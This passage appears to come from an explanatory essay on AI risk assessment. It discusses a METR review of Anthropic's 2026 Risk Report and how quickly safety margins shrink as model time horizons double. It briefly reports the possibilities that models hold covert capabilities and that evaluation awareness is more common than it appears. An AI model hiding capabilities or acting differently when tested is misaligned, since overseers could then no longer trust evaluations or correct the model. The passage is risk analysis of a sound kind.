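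By November the margin seemed smaller. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public information, METR again accepted that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Judgements like these don't stay valid for long when models improve quickly. Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026 came out six months apart, in February and August. At 3.6 months per doubling, time horizons more than triple in six months. If a model would need three times its current horizon to do serious harm, a judgement that was correct in one report could be wrong before the next. A tenfold margin would last about a year.

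These figures are reliable only if researchers know how capable the models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways its assessment could be wrong, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it seems. Covert capabilities would mean the margin is already smaller than tests indicate, and a sudden change could eliminate the rest of it from one model to the next.
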